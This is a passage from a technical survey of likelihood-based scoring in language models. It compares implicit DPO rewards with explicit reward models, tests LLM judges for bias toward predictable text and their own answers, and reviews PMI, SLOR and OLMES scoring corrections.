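Both models then reach perfect accuracy on the training set. On pairs of one-token answers that never appeared in training, the implicit model's accuracy is exactly 0.5 at every step. The rows for those tokens never change, so the two log-ratios stay equal and every comparison is a tie. The explicit model eventually ranks correctly every pair that the max-margin separator does. This separator is the direction that divides the chosen representations from the rejected ones with the widest gap, so the strength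 of the guarantee depends on the quality of the representations.

Real answers are long and reuse common words, so few of their tokens are new to the reward model. The theorem is therefore best read as an extreme case of the mechanism. It also predicts indifference, so it cannot by itself explain a reward that ranks paraphrases in the wrong order.

### Reversed rankings on Persona

Razin and colleagues found such reversals in an experiment with Persona, a dataset of statements that a model can agree or disagree with. They wrote four answers that agreed, such as "A truthful reply is yes", and four that disagreed, such as "My judgement: no". The chosen answer always agreed. They trained four models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters on 80 prompts, updating all the parameters, and tested them on 40 more. The paraphrases were "My response would be certainly" (or "absolutely") for agreement and "I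 lean toward nope" (or "not really") for disagreement.

| Answers | Prompts | Explicit accuracy | Implicit accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | training and test | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Paraphrased | training | 1.0 | 0.022 |
| Paraphrased | test | 1.0 | 0.019 |

The implicit reward ranked the answers correctly every time on new prompts, as long as the answers were familiar. But on paraphrases, it scored disagreement higher about 98 percent of the time. Other learning rates and values of β gave similar results.

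The wording of the answers suggests why the rankings reversed instead of becoming random. Two of the four rejected answers begin with "My", and so do both paraphrases of the chosen answers. Training lowers the probability of "My" as a first word, which may be enough to give a low score to an answer that goes on to agree. The paraphrases of the rejected answers begin with "I", which starts none of the training answers. If this is the reason, different paraphrases could have produced a much higher score, so 0.02 shouldn't be taken as a typical error rate. The result would still clearly show a reward that depends on tokens instead of meaning.

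### Paraphrases and translations of UltraFeedback

For a more realistic test, Razin and colleagues trained six models of 1 to 8 billion parameters three times each on 2,000 UltraFeedback pairs. They tested the models on 200 held-out pairs and on paraphrased, French and Spanish versions of the same pairs. They also used math and code problems to test a change of domain. The last column gives the number of runs, out of 18, in which each kind of reward was more accurate. Differences within one percentage point counted as ties.

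| Test pairs | Explicit accuracy | Implicit accuracy | Runs won (explicit to implicit) |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback, original | 0.752 | 0.646 | 18 to 0 |
| UltraFeedback, paraphrased | 0.687 | 0.579 | 18 to 0 |
| UltraFeedback, French | 0.645 | 0.616 | 13 to 2 |
| UltraFeedback, Spanish | 0.662 | 0.612 | 16 to 0 |
| RewardBench math | 0.513 | 0.737 | 4 to 14 |
| RewardMATH | 0.594 | 0.593 | 7 to 7 |
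| RewardBench code | 0.754 | 0.830 | 0 to 13 |

The explicit models were more accurate on every version of UltraFeedback, and Razin and colleagues conclude that implicit rewards are less robust to changes of wording. The drops in accuracy support this less clearly than the accuracy levels do. Paraphrasing lowered the accuracy of both kinds of reward by between 6 and 7 points. This removed 46 percent of the implicit reward's lead over chance and 26 percent of the explicit models' lead, but the gap between the two hardly changed. Translation lowered accuracy by 9 to 11 points for the explicit models and only 3 for the implicit ones, so the gap narrowed.

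Razin and colleagues would also attribute the original gap to wording. They regard the ordinary test set as a mild paraphrase test because the held-out answers resemble the training answers in meaning but use different words. This is plausible, but it means the UltraFeedback results can't separate sensitivity to wording from generally weaker learning.

The math experiment by Razin and colleagues gives a cleaner contrast because both kinds of reward were equally accurate on the original dataset. After training on 1,000 pairs from RewardMATH, both reached 97 percent accuracy on held-out pairs from that dataset. On RewardBench's math problems, the explicit models scored 98.8 percent and the implicit ones 51.5 percent, close to chance. Razin and colleagues count this as a change of wording within one subject, though the two datasets may also differ in other ways.

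The advantage of explicit rewards often disappeared or reversed when the domain changed. Implicit rewards trained on chat did far better than explicit ones on RewardBench math and somewhat better on code, and those trained on math also did better on code (74 percent against 60). Razin and colleagues do not establish why. A developer whose reward must score unfamiliar kinds of task therefore can't assume that the explicit version is safer.

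They ruled out two simpler explanations for the gap on chat data. The explicit model still did better than the implicit one when it averaged the representations at all positions in the answer instead of using only the last. Removing the reference model from the implicit reward didn't close the gap either, which suggests that a reference-free reward like SimPO's would not solve the problem.

### Whether a judge must also be able to generate

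A rival explanation is that an implicit reward has a harder job because the same model judges answers and learns to write them. For many tasks, checking an answer is easier than producing one, and an explicit reward model only has to check. Razin and colleagues find versions of this idea in earlier work by Dong and others and by Singhal and others.

They reply that an implicit reward depends on how much a probability has changed, and a tiny probability can grow severalfold and still be tiny. They prove that the reward can rank every correct answer above every incorrect one by a margin δ even if the total probability of correct answers grows by at most a factor of exp(δ/β). With β = 0.1 and a margin of 0.2, this factor is about 7.4. A model that initially produced a correct answer once in a billion attempts could therefore have an implicit reward that ranks answers perfectly, while still producing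 a correct answer only about seven times in a billion.

One test used Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a graph that visit every vertex once and return to the start. Verifying a proposed route only requires checking that each step follows an edge, but there is no known fast general method for finding a Hamiltonian cycle. Each prompt described a graph with 10 vertices, and the two answers listed the vertices in different orders, only one of which formed a Hamiltonian cycle. After Pythia 1B was trained on 1,000 such pairs, its implicit reward identified the correct route in 99.3 percent of 200 test pairs, compared with 98.0 percent for the explicit model. But when given one attempt per graph to produce a route, the implicit model never found a correct one, even for the training graphs.

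This is strong evidence against the claim that a model must learn to generate good answers before its implicit reward can recognize them. It doesn't settle whether the gap between checking and generating explains why DPO often produces worse policies than reinforcement learning with a separate reward model, as Swamy and others argue. Razin and colleagues accept that this explanation may be true, since their result concerns only the accuracy of the reward.

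### How much depends on the opening words

If the Persona reversal did come from the first word, the start of an answer deserves special attention. In *Shallow Preference Signals*, Qi, Qiu and colleagues (2025) trained on only the first part of both answers in each preference pair. DPO on full answers raised an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's length-controlled win rate from 21.5 to 24.9 percent. Training on the first half of each answer gave 25.2 percent, and training on the first 40 percent gave 24.9 percent. The benefit disappeared only when they cut the answers to the first quarter (21.1 percent).

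Explicit reward models showed much the same pattern, so the concentration seems to come from the preference data and not the form of the reward. Another version of *Shallow Preference Signals* reports it for human-written answers, so it isn't a by-product of machine-written text. DPO policies reflect it too. Qi and colleagues found that the KL divergence between a DPO policy and its reference model was highest in the first tokens and fell as the answer went on.

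A reward signal that appears early in a response can reflect substance. In an example from Qi and colleagues, one answer opens by stating that 9.9 is greater than 9.11 and the other opens by stating the reverse, so the first sentence settles which is correct. To test whether a reward depends on content or on a stock phrase, a developer can paraphrase only the opening sentence, then only the rest, and compare how many rankings change in each case.

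### POET and truncation to equal length

Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Bridging the Reward-Generation Gap in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, argue that DPO gives opening tokens too little weight. Early mistakes affect everything that follows, but the first few tokens contribute little to a sum over hundreds. Their method, POET, has no settings to tune. It cuts the longer answer in each pair to the length of the shorter one, then trains as usual.

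The original label may no longer be right once part of an answer is gone. To check, Xiao and colleagues had a model complete the truncated answers and scored the results with ArmoRM. The ranking survived in 91.4 to 98.5 percent of pairs, depending on the dataset. The next table shows DPO's results on AlpacaEval 2 without and with POET:

| Starting model | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate | Average length in characters |
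|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B base | 12.9% → 24.7% | 10.6% → 17.7% | 1,569 → 1,401 |
| Llama 3 8B base | 16.9% → 28.4% | 14.4% → 21.4% | 1,644 → 1,403 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 65.9% → 70.4% | 63.3% → 58.2% | 1,998 → 1,615 |
| Gemma 2 9B Instruct | 78.4% → 79.7% | 76.1% → 72.2% | 2,026 → 1,756 |

Much of POET's gain probably comes from comparing equal lengths rather than from focusing on openings. On the Mistral model, SamPO, which compares equal numbers of randomly chosen tokens, reached 22.4 percent, a gain of 9.5 points compared with POET's 11.8. Cutting each answer to half its own length, which leaves the lengths unequal, gave only 17.2 percent. Results with SimPO are better evidence that the openings themselves matter. SimPO's reward is already an average, and adding SamPO's sampling brought no improvement, but POET still added 4.2 points.

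The opening of a response has its largest effect in safety training, because a refusal usually begins with the first words. POET raised the share of safe responses to harmful requests from 45.2 to 82.1 percent for the Mistral model and from 78.3 to 87.3 percent for Llama 3.

POET is a poor fit for tasks where the decisive part comes last, such as the final answer to a math problem. It also lowered the length-controlled win rate by 2.8 points in a SimPO run on a dataset where the two answers differed little in quality. Because POET trains on the openings of answers, it could make a reward depend more on how an answer begins, so its higher win rates are not evidence that the reward follows meaning.

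### Remedies that keep the log-ratio

Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Unleashing Implicit Rewards*, come closest to a repair. They point out that ordinary training constrains only the total log-ratio of a finished answer. Many ways of distributing that total over the tokens fit the labels equally well, including some that reward formatting. Their model, IPVRM, instead trains the average log-ratio up to every position t:

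score(t) = (β / t) · (sum of the first t log-ratios)

The loss pushes this score above a margin at every position in a correct solution and below the negative of that margin at every position in a wrong one. Gao and colleagues tested the result on ProcessBench, which asks a model to locate errors in math solutions. The solutions there have a different format from those used in training. The scores are F1:

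| Model | DPO reward | IPVRM | Explicit model (Q-RM) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 27.8 | 39.1 | 38.2 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 27.5 | 34.0 | 27.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 31.9 | 38.3 | 37.7 |
| Qwen3 8B | 42.4 | 45.6 | 45.3 |

A log-ratio can therefore match an explicit model under a change of format, although the gain was much smaller on the largest model. On that model, IPVRM scored 46.8 percent when picking the best of several complete solutions in the familiar format, against 46.7 percent for DPO's reward. Giving more weight to later positions worked better for this task than favoring early ones, so the finding that signal is concentrated in openings doesn't apply to whole math solutions.

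Zhao, Wang and Wu (2026), in *Se-DPO*, keep the sum but give each token its own weight. A small network sets the weights from the size of the token's log-ratio and the reference model's uncertainty at that position, and updates them during training. Only a third of the tokens in the top fifth by weight early in training were still there late in training. On Llama 3 8B, the method had a raw AlpacaEval 2 win rate of 50.6 percent, compared with 40.8 percent for DPO, but its score on MT-Bench, a test of multi-turn conversation, fell from 8.2 to 6.9. Giving more weight to tokens that already have large log-ratios could strengthen a superficial cue.

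Neither result shows that an implicit reward can keep its rankings when someone rewords the answers, and as of December 2026 no one has convincingly shown that any remedy of this kind makes it do so. Razin and colleagues' analysis suggests that it may be worth trying to add paraphrases of both answers to the training pairs so that more tokens receive a direct update, though this might help only with the wordings the paraphrases cover. A developer who needs to rank differently worded answers within a familiar domain can more simply train an explicit reward model on the same pairs.

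## Testing whether a model judge favors text it finds predictable

Many developers prompt a general-purpose language model to choose the better of two answers instead of training a reward model. Such a judge's score isn't a sum over the answers' tokens, but text that is predictable to the judge may still be more likely to get a favorable verdict. Some researchers think this explains self-preference, the tendency of judges to favor their own answers.

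### Reading a score from the verdict

In *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, first released in 2024, Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2025) ask a judge for an explanation followed by a verdict of A, B or C (a tie). They read the model's probabilities at the position where the verdict's letter appears:

score of A = P("A") / (P("A") + P("B"))

If P("A") is 0.6 and P("B") is 0.2, A's score is 0.75. Judges often favor whichever answer comes first, so the researchers swap the answers, run the judge again and average the two scores. An answer that scores 0.75 in first position and 0.45 in second gets 0.60. For ratings, Ohi, Kaneko and colleagues (2024), in *Likelihood-based Mitigation of Evaluation Bias in Large Language Models*, average the possible ratings, weighted by the probability the judge gives each one.

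A written verdict doesn't show these probabilities, but it depends on them. If predictable wording raises P("A") from 0.45 to 0.55 and lowers P("B") by the same amount, a judge that always outputs its most likely token changes its verdict from B to A. A developer who sees only the written verdicts can therefore test for the bias.

### The perplexity-bin test

The test requires pairs of answers that people have already compared, and a judge whose token probabilities are available.

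1. Have the judge compare every pair in both orders.
2. Compute each answer's perplexity under the judge, given the prompt, and subtract B's from A's. Using the logarithm of perplexity keeps a few very unpredictable answers from dominating.
3. Sort the pairs into bins by this difference. In each bin, compute how often the judge chose A and how often people did.
4. Compare the two curves. People may also prefer predictable answers, so the bias is the amount by which the judge's choices depend on perplexity more than theirs do.
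5. Repeat the comparison separately for pairs that include one of the judge's own answers and pairs that don't.

Suppose that in the bin where A is much more predictable, people choose A 58 percent of the time and the judge chooses it 75 percent of the time. In the bin where B is much more predictable, people choose A 42 percent of the time and the judge chooses it 25 percent of the time. In both bins, the judge chooses the more predictable text 17 percentage points more often than people do.

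Careless human votes can produce part of such a gap. If A is better in 70 percent of the pairs in a bin, but a fifth of the votes are coin flips, people will choose A only 66 percent of the time. A perfect judge would choose A 70 percent of the time and so seem biased by 4 points. Length can also distort the result, because longer answers often have lower perplexity and many judges favor long answers. Repeating the test on pairs of similar length helps.

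Ohi and colleagues measure this bias in judges that give ratings with a single number, the BiasScore. They rescale the judge's and the human ratings to the same mean and range, subtract the human rating from the judge's, and compute the rank correlation between this difference and the text's log-probability. Zero means no bias, and a positive score means the judge overrates probable text.

When judging English sentences generated from structured data, GPT-3.5 had a BiasScore of 0.38 and Llama 2 13B had a BiasScore of 0.17. For grammatical corrections, the scores were 0.43 and 0.21. GPT-3.5 didn't provide the necessary probabilities, so its scores were calculated with Llama's. GPT-3.5 still had the higher scores, which suggests that it favored text that is predictable to language models in general. However, BiasScore uses the summed log-probability, so it can also reflect a preference for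 short outputs.

### The original evidence on self-preference

Wataoka and colleagues used 33,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena to measure self-preference in eight judges. They compared how often a judge agreed with people when people preferred the judge's own answer with how often it agreed when people preferred the other answer. For GPT-4, the rates were about 94 and 42 percent, and the 52-point difference was the largest of the eight. Vicuna-13B and Koala-13B also had a clear self-preference. The differences for the other five judges were closer to zero, and three of them were slightly negative.

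The bin test covered only the six open models, because perplexities weren't available for GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. It was meant to explain self-preference, but it left out the judge with the strongest self-preference. Four of the six models (Koala, OASST-Pythia and both sizes of Vicuna) depended on perplexity more than people did. StableLM showed no clear tendency. The paper's text includes Dolly among the models with the tendency, but a figure caption lists it as an exception.

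The most important comparison was between judges' own answers and other models' answers at similar perplexity differences. Four judges chose the two about equally often, with Dolly and StableLM again the exceptions. All the models also assigned lower perplexity to their own answers on average. Wataoka and colleagues conclude that self-preference bias is essentially a preference for low perplexity, which favors a judge's own answers because they are familiar to it.

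Their results don't fully support this. OASST-Pythia favored low-perplexity text more than people did and assigned lower perplexity to its own answers, yet its self-preference score was slightly negative, so a preference for low perplexity evidently doesn't always produce self-preference. Wataoka and colleagues also tested Llama 2 and Llama 3 models, whose judgments again depended on perplexity more than people's did. But the dataset contains no answers by these models, so the researchers couldn't test whether perplexity explains self-preference in them.

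### Self-preference after accounting for perplexity

*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, September 2026) supports part of the familiarity explanation. Judges from the Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5 families compared answers from all four families, and no model judged its own answers. Across 9,312 judgments, each family's answers received more support from the judge in that family than from the other three judges, by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points.

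Text from a judge's own family was also much more predictable to that judge. Its average log-probability per token was −0.69, compared with −1.38 for other families' text (perplexities of about 2 and 4). In a regression that controlled for quality, style and length, an answer's odds of support were 35 percent higher if it came from the judge's family. Adding the difference in predictability to the regression reduced this figure to 12 percent, which was still statistically significant.

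On the regression's log-odds scale, the drop is 61 percent. Awuni and colleagues warn against reading this as the share that predictability causes, because coefficients in such models can change for technical reasons when a variable is added. A third property could also make an answer both more predictable and more appealing to the judge. Awuni and colleagues measured predictability only on the first 400 characters, so the figure might change with a longer excerpt.

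Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested self-preference with yes-or-no criteria. On LiveCodeBench, each criterion is whether a program passes a particular test, and on IFEval, it is whether a response follows an instruction that software can check. HealthBench has more subjective criteria for medical conversations. They counted how often a judge marked a criterion as met when the output had failed it, then divided the rate for the judge's own outputs by the rate for outputs from unrelated models, so a ratio of 1 means no self-preference.

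To account for familiarity, they sorted the outputs into quarters by perplexity under each of nine open models. If low perplexity explained the bias, the ratio within a quarter would be close to 1. In the most predictable quarter, it was 1.48 on LiveCodeBench (95 percent confidence interval 1.10 to 2.61), 1.03 on HealthBench (1.01 to 1.06) and 0.94 on IFEval (0.89 to 1.03). The other quarters contained too few of the judges' own outputs for reliable estimates.

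The programming result is the main evidence that self-preference persists at low perplexity. The excess on HealthBench is tiny, and the correct answers there came from a vote among five models. But a quarter is a wide bin, so a judge's own programs may still be the most predictable ones within it, and perplexity could explain some of the remaining 48 percent.

The ratio varied more clearly with self-recognition. When Pombal and colleagues asked each judge whether it had written each program, the ratio was 1.88 for the judge's own programs that it recognized and 0.72 for those it didn't.

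Self-preference may also be less common than early results suggested. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) reanalyzed an experiment by Laurito and others in which five models chose between human-written and model-written descriptions of products, papers and films. After accounting for each writer's general appeal and each judge's general leaning toward model text, models chose their own descriptions only 1.9 points more often than expected, and the interval included zero. But all five models chose GPT-4's product descriptions 77 to 95 percent of the time, compared with 36 percent for people.

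If each judge favored text that had low perplexity under that judge, its own text should have had an extra advantage. But the reanalysis didn't measure perplexity, and it covers only models released by 2024. Żatuchin runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands, and discloses that the question is relevant to the company's business.

Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, removed differences in wording by having ten models each select sets of 20 story ideas from the same 200 prewritten sentences. The models then rated all the sets. They no longer rated their own selections higher after the researchers accounted for selection quality and judge strictness and excluded two judges that gave nearly every set similar ratings.

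Chae and colleagues count this against the familiarity explanation, since a model's own selections should be the most familiar to it. This is weak evidence because they didn't measure perplexity, and a model may often select sentences that aren't especially predictable to it. Their second experiment is more convincing. Labeling a set "your own selection" rather than another language model's raised its rating by 0.43 on a seven-point scale, no matter who had selected it. The sentences were identical under both labels, so familiarity can't explain the difference. Developers can avoid this effect by hiding who wrote each answer.

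### English answers and perplexity

Judges also favor some languages over others. Perplexity may explain this, because a model trained on little Yoruba will assign Yoruba text low probability. *Fairness or Fluency?* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tested this explanation with professionally translated exam questions in English and 14 other languages. Seven judges had to choose between a correct and an incorrect answer and were told to ignore the language.

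When both answers were in the same language, the judges were most accurate in European languages and least accurate in Swahili and Yoruba. The gap was smaller for mathematics and engineering than for psychology or business. When the question and only one of the answers were in English, most judges favored the English answer, whether or not it was correct.

When the question was not in English, Aya-Expanse-32B still favored English answers almost always, while M-Prometheus-14B usually favored answers in the language of the question. Perplexity might explain M-Prometheus-14B's preference, since text is usually easier to predict when it continues in the same language, but it doesn't explain Aya-Expanse-32B's preference well.

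An exam answer can have high perplexity under a judge model merely because its phrasing differs from the judge's own. To account for this, Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4.1 rewrite the answers in the judge's style, then computed perplexity only over the words that carried the content. For M-Prometheus-14B, the correlation between this perplexity and the judge's preference was only about −0.3 to −0.4, so perplexity alone accounts for roughly 9 to 16 percent of the variance in preference.

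An English answer also did better against a Chinese answer than against another English answer when the perplexity difference was the same. Adding language to a regression on perplexity improved predictions most for Yoruba and only slightly for Chinese.

The study may underestimate how much familiarity matters. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that imperfect rewriting adds noise to the perplexities, which can make language seem more important than it is. Tokenizers also often split words in less common languages into more pieces, some of them easy to predict, so a Yoruba answer may have the same perplexity as an English one even though it is much less familiar to the model. Because the answers are translations of each other, comparing their total log-probabilities would avoid this tokenizer problem.

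### Whether predictable text is better text

Part of the preference for predictable text may be justified. A grammatical error makes a sentence both less predictable and worse, so a judge of grammar should give it a lower score. Smooth wording is weak evidence of relevance, which depends on whether the sentence describes only what is in the source data. Ohi and colleagues found somewhat smaller biases for qualities of the text itself, such as fluency, than for criteria that depend on the source data. GPT-3.5's BiasScore was 0.26 for fluency and 0.43 for relevance.

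Human votes separate bias from quality imperfectly because people also reward eloquence. Tasks with verifiable answers provide a firmer standard. If a program fails a test, a judge that says it passes is wrong, however well the program reads. Żatuchin cites a study by Wei-Lin Chen and others in which strong judges that preferred their own answers on such tasks were mostly justified, because those answers were correct.

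To avoid counting justified preferences, Pombal and colleagues looked only at failed criteria. On LiveCodeBench, GPT-5 wrongly marked as passed 38 percent of the tests that its own programs had failed, compared with 1.9 percent for programs by unrelated models. A strong model's mistakes may be harder to spot, which could explain part of the gap but not all of it. On tests that both GPT-5's and Claude Sonnet's programs had failed, GPT-5 was still 5.5 times as likely to pass its own program as Sonnet's.

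Even this design can't show that GPT-5 favors its own writing. A model that misreads a problem while solving it may misread it the same way while judging, and so approve its own wrong solution. The effect would be real and harmful, but rewording the program wouldn't reduce it.

A more direct test would be to take only answers known to be wrong and check whether the judge approves the more predictable ones more often, then take only correct answers and check whether it rejects the less predictable ones more often. A developer could go further and give the judge two equally correct versions of an answer in different wording, as in the paraphrase tests of implicit rewards. Awuni and colleagues also call for an experiment that changes predictability while holding quality fixed. None of the studies described here ran one.

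### Corrections and their results

Ohi and colleagues propose a correction that changes only the judge's prompt. They rate a set of training examples with the judge and find the eight most biased ones, in which the text was probable and overrated or improbable and underrated. They put these in the prompt with the human ratings in place of the judge's. The baseline prompt also contained eight examples, chosen at random, so the comparison isolates the effect of choosing biased ones:

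| Task | Judge | BiasScore | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences from data | GPT-3.5 | 0.38 → 0.32 | 0.48 → 0.58 |
| Sentences from data | Llama 2 13B | 0.17 → 0.02 | 0.40 → 0.46 |
| Grammatical corrections | GPT-3.5 | 0.43 → 0.37 | 0.45 → 0.52 |
| Grammatical corrections | Llama 2 13B | 0.21 → 0.18 | 0.48 → 0.52 |

All the changes are in the right direction, and the judges' better agreement with people suggests that they weren't just becoming more random. But only GPT-3.5's rise from 0.48 to 0.58 was statistically significant at the 5 percent level, and most of its bias remained. The method also requires human ratings and room in the prompt for eight examples, so it works best for short texts.

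Panels of judges are a more common remedy. Pombal and colleagues took a majority vote among five judges from different model families. On LiveCodeBench, the self-preference ratio fell from 20.2 to 4.2 for GPT-5's programs and from 1.8 to 1.3 for Claude Sonnet's. On IFEval, none of the individual changes was significant. The bias survived partly because the judges made some of the same mistakes. They agreed more than chance would predict even on criteria that every model had failed, where they could agree only on a wrong verdict.

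Koyama, Wada and colleagues (2026), in *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*, report that a panel also reduced self-preference among models that judge image captions, without making the scores less accurate. They hypothesize that judges favor captions to which they assign high probability, as text-only judges seem to. Wataoka and colleagues propose giving a judge less weight on answers to which it assigns especially high probability, but they didn't test the idea.

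A panel can cancel out preferences that differ between judges, but not one they share. If every judge finds the same polished, conventional prose predictable and favors it, the majority vote will favor it too. Judges from different companies can share a preference, as they did for GPT-4's product descriptions in Żatuchin's reanalysis. The mix of judges also matters. In Awuni and colleagues' study, panels in which one judge shared a family with one candidate reached a different outcome from a balanced panel in 18.5 percent of comparisons, so adding a second judge from one candidate's family can't be assumed harmless.

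Adjusting for answer quality improves the measurement of self-preference but doesn't correct the judges' verdicts. Comparing each judge's support for its own model family with its support for other families gave Qwen a bias of 16 points and Yi almost none, mainly because Qwen's answers were better. When Awuni and colleagues compared different judges' support for the same family, both had a bias of 7.6 points. Adding human verdicts to their regression barely changed the family effect, though the two annotators had agreed on only 266 of 400 pairs.

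Removing differences in style can change a judge's verdicts. Żatuchin cites work by Zhi-Yuan Chen and others in which rewriting both answers in one style reduced self-preference by a third to a half. A developer could also subtract a fitted perplexity trend from a judge's scores, but as with length, this risks removing real differences in quality. None of these studies tested this correction.

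## Testing and correcting for word frequency and choice of phrase

A common phrase can have a higher probability than a rare one that fits better, merely because its words are common. The usual correction estimates how probable the phrase would be regardless of context and subtracts that from its score. This works when how common a phrase is has no relation to whether it is right, but it makes scores worse when common phrases tend to be right or rare ones tend to be wrong.

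### Why a good answer can have a low probability

*Surface Form Competition* gives an example from a benchmark of commonsense questions, in which someone wants to submerge himself in water and the options are a coffee cup, a whirlpool bath, a cup and a puddle. Only the whirlpool bath makes sense, but the phrase is rare. A language model also spreads its probability over every string it could write, not just these four. Much of the probability for the right idea goes to "bathtub" and "a bathtub", which are not on the list.

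The paper calls this splitting of probability among wordings "surface form competition." It lowers the scores of ideas that people can express in many ways. GPT-3, for example, correctly chooses "USA" over "Canada" as the most populous nation in North America, but it chooses "Canada" when the other option is "U.S. of A." Adding up the probabilities of all the wordings would fix this, but nobody can list them all.

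### Subtracting a prior

The proposed correction compares an answer's probability after the question with its probability after a neutral prompt:

PMI score = log P(answer | question) − log P(answer | neutral prompt)

Pointwise mutual information (PMI) here measures how much the question raises the answer's probability. The neutral prompt is a short string that only indicates what kind of text comes next, such as "because" when the task is to find a cause. The paper calls this version domain-conditional PMI. It uses a neutral prompt because a model's estimates vary wildly when an answer has no context.

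With invented probabilities for the bath question, the calculation looks like this:

| Answer | After the question | After the neutral prompt | Ratio | PMI score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cup | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.5 | −0.69 |
| whirlpool bath | 0.01 | 0.0005 | 20 | 3.00 |
| bathtub (not an option) | 0.30 | 0.015 | 20 | 3.00 |

Given the question, "cup" is four times as probable as "whirlpool bath". But the question halves the probability of "cup" and makes "whirlpool bath" 20 times as probable as it is without the question, so "whirlpool bath" has the higher PMI score. "Bathtub" is 30 times as probable as "whirlpool bath" but has the same PMI score, so PMI also corrects for probability being split between wordings of the same answer. This holds only if the question raises the probability of both wordings by the same factor. A question about a luxury hotel might raise "whirlpool bath" more.

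This score can overrate very rare strings. If a string has a probability of one in a trillion after the neutral prompt and one in a billion after the question, its ratio is 1,000. It would score higher than both bath answers, even though the model would almost never write it. PMI is therefore safest for choosing from a short list of sensible candidates.

### Where the subtraction helped and where it failed

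*Surface Form Competition* tested PMI on 16 tasks with GPT-2 and GPT-3 models of eight sizes. PMI was best or tied for best on 62.5 to 87 percent of the tasks, depending on the model. The table gives the largest GPT-3 model's accuracy, in percent, on six of the tasks. The "no question" column gives the accuracy from ranking the answers by their probability after the neutral prompt alone.

| Task | Chance | No question | Raw sum | Average per token | PMI |
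|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA (science) | 25 | 10.6 | 33.2 | 43.8 | 58.0 |
| CommonsenseQA | 20 | 16.3 | 61.0 | 57.4 | 66.7 |
| ARC Challenge (harder school science) | 25 | 22.6 | 40.2 | 43.2 | 45.5 |
| COPA (causes and effects) | 50 | 56.0 | 85.2 | 82.8 | 89.2 |
| ARC Easy (easier school science) | 25 | 36.2 | 73.5 | 67.0 | 63.3 |
| HellaSwag (continuing a passage) | 25 | 43.5 | 57.6 | 77.2 | 53.5 |

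The "no question" column helps explain the pattern. On OpenBookQA, choosing the most popular phrase is right only 10.6 percent of the time, far below chance, so the right answers tend to be unusual phrases and subtracting popularity helps almost automatically. On ARC Easy and HellaSwag, choosing the most popular phrase does much better than chance, so subtracting popularity discards useful evidence. COPA is an exception, because PMI helped even though popularity was slightly informative.

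The paper's explanations for the failures fit this reading. Many right answers in ARC Easy are stock phrases. HellaSwag's wrong endings, which GPT-2 wrote, are often on topic but strange in themselves. A strange ending is improbable with or without the passage before it, so PMI cancels out the low probability that would have marked it as wrong.

Anyone with labeled examples can run the same check before choosing a score. If accuracy without the question is near or below chance, subtracting the prior is unlikely to hurt. If it is well above chance, the developer has to decide whether the prior is a legitimate clue or an accident of how someone wrote the wrong answers.

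The paper also tested whether competition between wordings causes the errors. In COPA, a model picks the more plausible of two causes or effects of an event. The experiment swapped the two halves of each sentence, so that the options came first and the model scored the same final text after each one. This removed the competition between wordings. In one example, "it was 3 AM" was about 55 times as probable as "it was 3:30AM" in the original order, but after the swap the final text was nearly as probable following one option as the other.

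The overall results are less clear, and PMI's benefit is still better established than the explanation for it. If competition were the main problem, the swap should have brought the raw score close to PMI's. Instead, it raised the raw score's accuracy for four of the eight models, lowered it for three and left one unchanged. For the largest model, accuracy fell from 85.2 to 83.6 percent, well short of PMI's 89.2 on the original sentences. The paper suggests that the swapped sentences may read less naturally.

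### How benchmarks choose a scoring rule

No rule was best everywhere in these tests, so benchmark designers now tend to choose one for each task. *OLMES* compared raw sums, averages per token, averages per character and PMI on ten benchmarks with 15 base models, which are models without instruction training. It settled on these rules:

| Rule | Benchmarks | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| PMI, with "Answer:" as the neutral prompt | ARC Challenge, CommonsenseQA, OpenBookQA | Answers often contain unexpected words |
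| Average per character | ARC Easy, HellaSwag, PIQA, Social IQa, MMLU | Usually the most accurate, and cheaper than PMI |
| Raw sum | BoolQ, WinoGrande | Answers are single words, or the scored text is the same for both options |

PMI was the best rule for all 15 models on OpenBookQA, and the average per character was the best for all 15 on HellaSwag. On MMLU, PMI was best for eight models and the average per character for seven, and *OLMES* chose the average per character, which takes less compute. Using one fixed rule per benchmark lowered scores by an average of at most 1.1 points compared with picking the best rule for each model.

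That largest loss was on BoolQ, where every answer is "yes" or "no". It arose partly because dividing by characters slightly improved some models' accuracy. "Yes" has one more letter than "no", so its negative score is divided by a larger number and moves closer to zero, which favors it. Accuracy alone therefore can't show whether a correction is sound or just happened to help.

Another option is to list the answers in the prompt, each with a letter, and compare the probabilities of the letters instead of the answers' wording. A rare phrase then has no direct disadvantage. Llama 3 70B scored 93.7 percent on ARC Challenge in this format, compared with 69.0 percent when *OLMES* scored the full answers. The format can also change comparisons between models. Llama 2 13B and Llama 3 8B scored 59.4 and 60.2 percent on a leaderboard that used full answers, but they were 11 points apart in Meta's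 results with letters.

Small models often can't answer multiple-choice questions by letter. On ARC Challenge, the eight weakest of the 15 models scored close to chance with letters but above chance on full answers. One 7-billion-parameter model began to learn the letter format only after about 400 billion tokens of training. *OLMES* therefore runs both formats and reports the better result. The choice between raw, averaged and PMI scores matters most for small models and early checkpoints.

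### SLOR and how much correction a model needs

PMI needs a question, but a similar correction works for sentences on their own. The syntactic log-odds ratio, or SLOR, uses word frequency as the prior:

SLOR = (p − u) / n

Here p is the sentence's log-probability, n is its number of tokens, and u is its unigram log-probability, which depends only on how frequent each token is. Hu and colleagues show that SLOR is the average PMI between each word and the words before it. SLOR therefore measures how much the context helps, on average, to predict each word.

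SLOR always subtracts the whole of u. Tjuatja and colleagues question this and propose a score, MORCELA, that learns how much to subtract:

MORCELA = (p − βu + γ) / n

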